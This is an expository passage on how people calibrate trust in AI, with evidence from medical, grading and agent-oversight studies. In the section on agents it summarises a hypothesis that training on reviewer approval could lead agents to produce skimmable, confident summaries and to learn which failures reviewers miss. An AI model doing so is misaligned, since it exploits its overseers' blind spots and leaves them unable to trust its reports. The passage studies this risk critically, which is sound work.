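Trust can match a system's average performance and still be wrong for particular cases. Suppose X-ray software makes mistakes on 1% of 9,000 ordinary X-rays and on 20% of 1,000 X-rays that show old lung scars. Its overall error rate is 2.9%, or 290 errors in 10,000 X-rays. A radiologist who expects it to be right about 97% of the time is correct on average, but trusts it far too much on scarred lungs, where it makes 200 of its 290 errors. Knowing that the software is less reliable on scarred lungs would help her much more than becoming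 more suspicious of it in general.

Lee and See call this property specificity. It also applies to time, since a radiologist's trust should fall if an update makes the software worse. A related property, resolution, is how much trust changes when the system's capability changes. Most participants in the heart-sound experiment had poor resolution because, as the AI's accuracy dropped to zero, their trust in it fell more slowly than their confidence in themselves.

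### How correct outputs reduce checking

Reviewers mostly learn about a system from the errors they notice. If an AI gets 50 of 1,000 outputs wrong, a reviewer who catches 60% of the errors sees 30 and may conclude that the AI is wrong 3% of the time. A hurried reviewer who catches 10% sees five and may put the error rate at 0.5%. The hurried reviewer therefore seems to have more reason to trust the AI and check even less. Checking less is sensible if the AI is that accurate, but reviewers cannot tell whether it is from their own experience.

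AI agents often stop to ask for permission, so their reviewers face this problem many times an hour. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a 2026 position paper by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, describes "approval fatigue", in which people who approve one request after another stop paying attention to what the requests say. The paper also cites research on experienced software developers who treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests.

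### After a visible error

Seeing a system fail can have the opposite effect. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with 2,367 participants in total. In the first, 361 people predicted how well real business students had done, using information from their applications, and a statistical model made the same predictions. Some participants first saw 15 of the model's forecasts alongside the true results, some saw how their own forecasts turned out, some saw both, and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a bonus of up to $10.

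In all five studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, a model was more accurate than people, but participants who had watched it perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform a person. The researchers concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake.

Errors were unavoidable in these tasks because nobody can predict a student's career exactly, so anyone who watched the model saw it fail. Participants also had to accept all of its next ten forecasts or none, whereas a reviewer can usually reject one output and keep using the system. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Letting reviewers edit outputs may therefore keep them from abandoning a good system, though some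 of their edits will make correct outputs wrong.

### When most alarms are false

A system that alerts hospital staff to sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, was often wrong in an independent test. Wong and colleagues published the test in 2021, after applying a model from Epic, a large American supplier of medical records software, to 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays. The model would have flagged 18% of all stays, but only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, and it missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. At that rate, a nurse who responded to ten flagged patients would have a 28% chance of finding no sepsis.

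Wong and colleagues measured the model's accuracy but not how staff reacted to it. Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied reactions to a different kind of alert, the reminders that medical records software shows to primary care clinicians. Clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a patient's visit. They also became less likely to accept reminders as more of them were repeats. Clinicians who ignore most reminders will miss some important ones.

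Epic revised its model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients. Other sepsis systems have done better. Henry and colleagues (2022) found that clinicians at hospitals using TREWS, a system from Johns Hopkins, evaluated 89% of its alerts and confirmed 38% of those. In 2024 Arabi and colleagues reported a randomised trial of simple rule-based alerts in about 60,000 patients in Saudi Arabia. Deaths within 90 days were 15% lower with the alerts, after statistical adjustment. So staff do not inevitably ignore alerts, and even a fairly crude alert can be worth having if it leads to faster treatment. A hospital still needs to measure how many alerts staff act on, because it cannot infer this from the model's accuracy.

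### Correct prompts that cardiologists rejected

Underreliance also occurs with systems that are rarely wrong. *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (Playford, Brescacin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI that looks for a dangerous narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. Five cardiologists at an Arkansas hospital each read 200 heart ultrasounds twice, once with the AI and once without. Half of the patients had severe narrowing, and the AI flagged all 100 of them.

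| Severe cases the cardiologists identified | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| High-gradient (large pressure drop across the valve) | 94.0% | 97.4% |
| Low-gradient (smaller pressure drop, harder to recognise) | 66.4% | 71.7% |
| All severe cases | 79.4% | 83.8% |

None of these improvements was statistically significant. With the AI's help, the five cardiologists together missed about 81 of 500 severe readings, compared with about 103 without it. The AI had given a correct prompt for each of the 81. But the cardiologists read about a quarter faster with the AI and made better decisions about which patients to refer for further tests, so some patients may have benefited even when the diagnosis stayed wrong.

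Playford and colleagues attribute the errors partly to entrenched habits. One experienced cardiologist's sensitivity did not improve, and the overall gain in accuracy became significant when the researchers excluded that person. But they decided to do so after seeing the results, and excluding a reader who did not improve will raise the average.

The cardiologists may also have had good reason to doubt the AI, even though it found every severe case. It wrongly flagged 18 of the 50 patients with moderate narrowing. The software automatically applies guideline thresholds similar to those the researchers used to define severe cases, which made a perfect score easier to achieve. In an earlier American validation, it found 82% of severe cases. Low-gradient narrowing is also hard to confirm without further tests, which the cardiologists did not have. The AI's maker, Echo IQ, sponsored the study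 and paid several of the researchers.

### What an AI label changes

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether 1,339 Greek teachers would defer more to wrong advice when it was labelled as coming from AI. Each teacher saw a student's five answers, already marked as correct or incorrect, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw work that deserved 8, and others saw work that deserved 2, so the proposed grade was always wrong. The researchers randomly attributed it to a colleague or an AI system, then asked each teacher to assign their own grade.

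| Average distance from the fair grade | Grade labelled human | Grade labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed grade 3 points too low | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Proposed grade 3 points too high | 1.93 | 1.81 |

When the proposed grade was too harsh, teachers' own grades were further from the fair grade if they believed the proposal came from AI. The difference was 0.3 points, or 22%, after adjustment. When the proposed grade was too generous, the AI label made no significant difference. This is overreliance, and it would harm students who deserved better grades.

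The wrong grade itself influenced teachers more than whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a colleague. Even when they thought a colleague had proposed the harsh grade, their own grades were 1.4 points off on average, although the correct answer was easy to work out. Physicians also followed wrong advice under either label, and *Investigating physician trust in AI systems* reports that those with less expertise in the task followed it more.

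Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers accept a harsh AI grade because harshness makes the AI seem competent. The evidence for this is weak. The researchers asked teachers about the AI's competence only after the grading, and on average teachers rated it as less able than a human colleague. Teachers also leaned slightly against letting AI grade students. A school that surveyed these teachers would have found scepticism, and might have expected them to correct harsh AI grades more than they did.

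### Whether using AI weakens the reviewer

Reviewers who rely on AI may also lose the skill they need to check it, as Bainbridge warned of plant operators. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The AI switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with examinations done without it in roughly the three months after.

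Before they started using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found adenomas in 22.4% of 648 patients, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the fall reflects lost skill, about 60 in every 1,000 patients would leave with adenomas that the same doctors would previously have found.

The fall has other possible explanations. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, an expert in clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that this extra work might have caused the fall. The patients may also have changed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. Examinations with AI in the later period found adenomas in 25.3%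 of patients, below the 28.4% the doctors found before they had AI. Loss of skill could explain that, but so could a group of patients with fewer adenomas to find. Advanced adenomas are the kind most likely to become cancer, and the number found per examination did not change.

A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

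| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors' detection improved significantly while they used the AI. Neither group's detection changed significantly between the first and last phases. Given the trial's size, the experienced doctors are unlikely to have had a lasting drop as big as the one in the Polish study, though the two studies counted different kinds of growths.

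The trials also measured different things. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade after doctors stop using AI. They also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline after AI was introduced, though doctors may have improved over that time for other reasons. The review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* fairly calls the evidence inconsistent. Nobody has shown that routine use of AI permanently reduces skill, but the risk is reason enough for a hospital to measure its doctors' performance without AI.

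People can also learn the AI's mistakes. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, volunteers classified images in a simple medical-style task, some with help from an AI that was systematically wrong about one kind of image. Those with the AI's help made more errors on that kind of image than those who worked alone, and kept making them after the AI was removed. The task was so easy that people working alone rarely made mistakes on the other images, so the errors came from the advice and not from a loss of practice.

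#### Agents and the people who oversee them

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that AI agents make this problem worse. Users must pursue their own goal while judging the agent's plan, its choice of tools and the possible consequences of each step, all faster than they can read. As users do less of the work themselves, they lose the knowledge they need to judge it.

They also describe a possible feedback loop in training. Developers often use people's approval as a sign that an agent did well. If tired reviewers approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, training could produce more of them, which would make careful review even less likely. An agent might also learn which failures reviewers tend to miss.

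Mitchell and her co-authors answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person is supposed to authorise. They accept that better tools would help, but point out that a better screen cannot make up for a shift that is too long.

The argument is plausible, but much of the evidence is indirect. It includes developers' own accounts of losing focus and a study of brain activity in people writing essays with AI, which is a different task from overseeing an agent. The training loop is a hypothesis, and no study cited in the paper follows the same reviewers of agents over months to test whether they catch fewer errors.

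Among other remedies, the paper proposes rotating people between doing a task with AI and doing it without. The Polish doctors already alternated this way, and their detection without AI still fell. If AI caused that fall, rotation is not enough, and organisations would also need to test reviewers' unaided skill.

### Who takes the blame

When a reviewer misses a bad decision, theirs is often the only name on it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that reviewers like this can take the blame for systems they barely controlled. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but here the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its makers.

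One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control. Accounts of the crash focused on the pilots' mistakes. Elish argued that automation had contributed to those mistakes by leaving the pilots little practice at flying by hand and then returning control to them in an emergency.

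The death of Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018 shows how responsibility can be divided in court. A self-driving Uber test car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but they charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who had been looking at her phone. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Vasquez bore some blame because a driver watching the road might have prevented the crash, but investigators also criticised Uber's safety culture, including its poor supervision of its drivers.

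A fair way to judge a reviewer is by how many similar errors attentive colleagues catch under the same conditions. In the experiment with AI-drafted messages, physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, so missing one under those conditions is not unusual, and punishing the physician who did would not make the next patient safer. If colleagues catch 95% of such errors, a reviewer who misses one deserves more scrutiny. Hospitals and courts could get this comparison from tests with planted errors, but not from a reviewer's signature.

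### Patients and the public

Many patients doubt that hospitals will manage AI well. Nong and Platt (2025), in *Patients' Trust in Health Systems to Use Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,039 American adults in 2023. About 66% had little trust in their health system to use AI responsibly, and 58% had little trust in it to make sure an AI tool did not harm them.

Telling people that a doctor worked with an AI system does not necessarily reassure them. In experiments with 2,280 people, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) attributed the same medical advice to a doctor, an AI system, or a doctor working with AI. People considered the advice less reliable and less empathetic if AI was involved, even alongside a doctor. In a related experiment, published in 2025, the same researchers showed 1,276 American adults advertisements for fictional doctors. People rated doctors who used AI as less competent,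 trustworthy and empathetic, even if the doctors used it only for administration.

These ratings concern labels, and people can react more favourably to actual AI text. Cavalier and colleagues (2025) showed patients replies to medical messages. Patients rated the AI-drafted replies 0.30 points higher than the human-drafted ones on a five-point satisfaction scale. Telling them that AI had written a reply lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with saying that a human had.

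Disclosure therefore reduces trust, which gives organisations a reason to keep quiet about using AI. Schilke and Reimann (2025) found the same effect outside medicine. Across 13 experiments, people trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI, regardless of how the disclosure was worded. But trust fell further when someone else exposed the use of AI. Late disclosure also counted against Utah's prescription pilot, which the medical board learned of only after launch.

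People may care more about having a way to challenge a decision. In a 2025 survey of 3,513 people in the United Kingdom by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, and about two-thirds said the same of clear procedures for appealing to a human. Respondents were judging hypothetical safeguards, so the results do not show that people would trust a particular hospital more after it introduced them.

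An organisation should not aim only to raise these figures. If its reviewers catch few errors, a notice that a professional checks every decision would lead people to trust the process more than they should.

### Records that keep trust accurate

Reviewers can calibrate their trust only if they find out whether they were right. The simplest record for this purpose lists every case in which the reviewer overrode the AI, along with what later evidence showed. Suppose a radiologist overrides the X-ray software in 60 of 1,000 cases:

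| | Overrides | Later proved right | Later proved wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with old lung scars | 30 | 27 | 3 |
| Other patients | 30 | 8 | 22 |

The radiologist was right in 35 of the 60 overrides, including 27 of the 30 on scarred lungs but only eight of the 30 in other cases. The radiologist should keep overriding the software on scarred lungs, but should look for stronger evidence before overriding it in other cases, unless the eight correct overrides there prevented much more harm than the 22 wrong ones caused.

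The hospital cannot detect overreliance from a record of overrides alone, because the record leaves out the 940 outputs the radiologist accepted. It would also have to check a random sample of those outputs, as with the unflagged benefits claims.

Feedback works best as a summary by type of case. A doctor who hears about one dramatic failure may abandon a good system, as Dietvorst's participants did. The experiments with a meaningless AI label showed that seeing every result as it happens is not enough. A summary should also show how often the reviewer would have been wrong without the AI. However, Dietvorst's results suggest that some people will prefer their own judgement even after seeing this.

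Other signals can show that reviewers' attention is slipping before outcomes are known. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests tracking whether reviews get shorter while approval rates stay the same, whether review time fails to increase for more complex work, and whether reviewers stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. None of these proves carelessness, because experienced people often work faster. The paper also warns that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance. If managers use the figures to judge staff, reviewers may leave files open longer or override a few outputs to appear diligent. Hospitals could reduce this risk by showing each reviewer's results only to that reviewer and reporting totals to managers.

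Published error rates would let patients and claimants judge how much to trust the system too. Useful reports would include the share of decisions still wrong after review, with separate figures for missed problems, for false alarms, and for the types of case the system handles worst. They would also include the software version and how the organisation found the errors. A single accuracy figure can do harm, as the 96% in the heart-sound experiment may have done.

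Some evidence suggests that warning people about AI errors makes them more alert to them. In an experiment reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants who had been warned that the AI could be wrong said afterwards that they had noticed errors, compared with 82% of those who had not. The two groups' estimates of how often the AI was wrong did not differ significantly, at 24% and 21%, so people given a general warning would still need the published figures to know how often a system makes mistakes.
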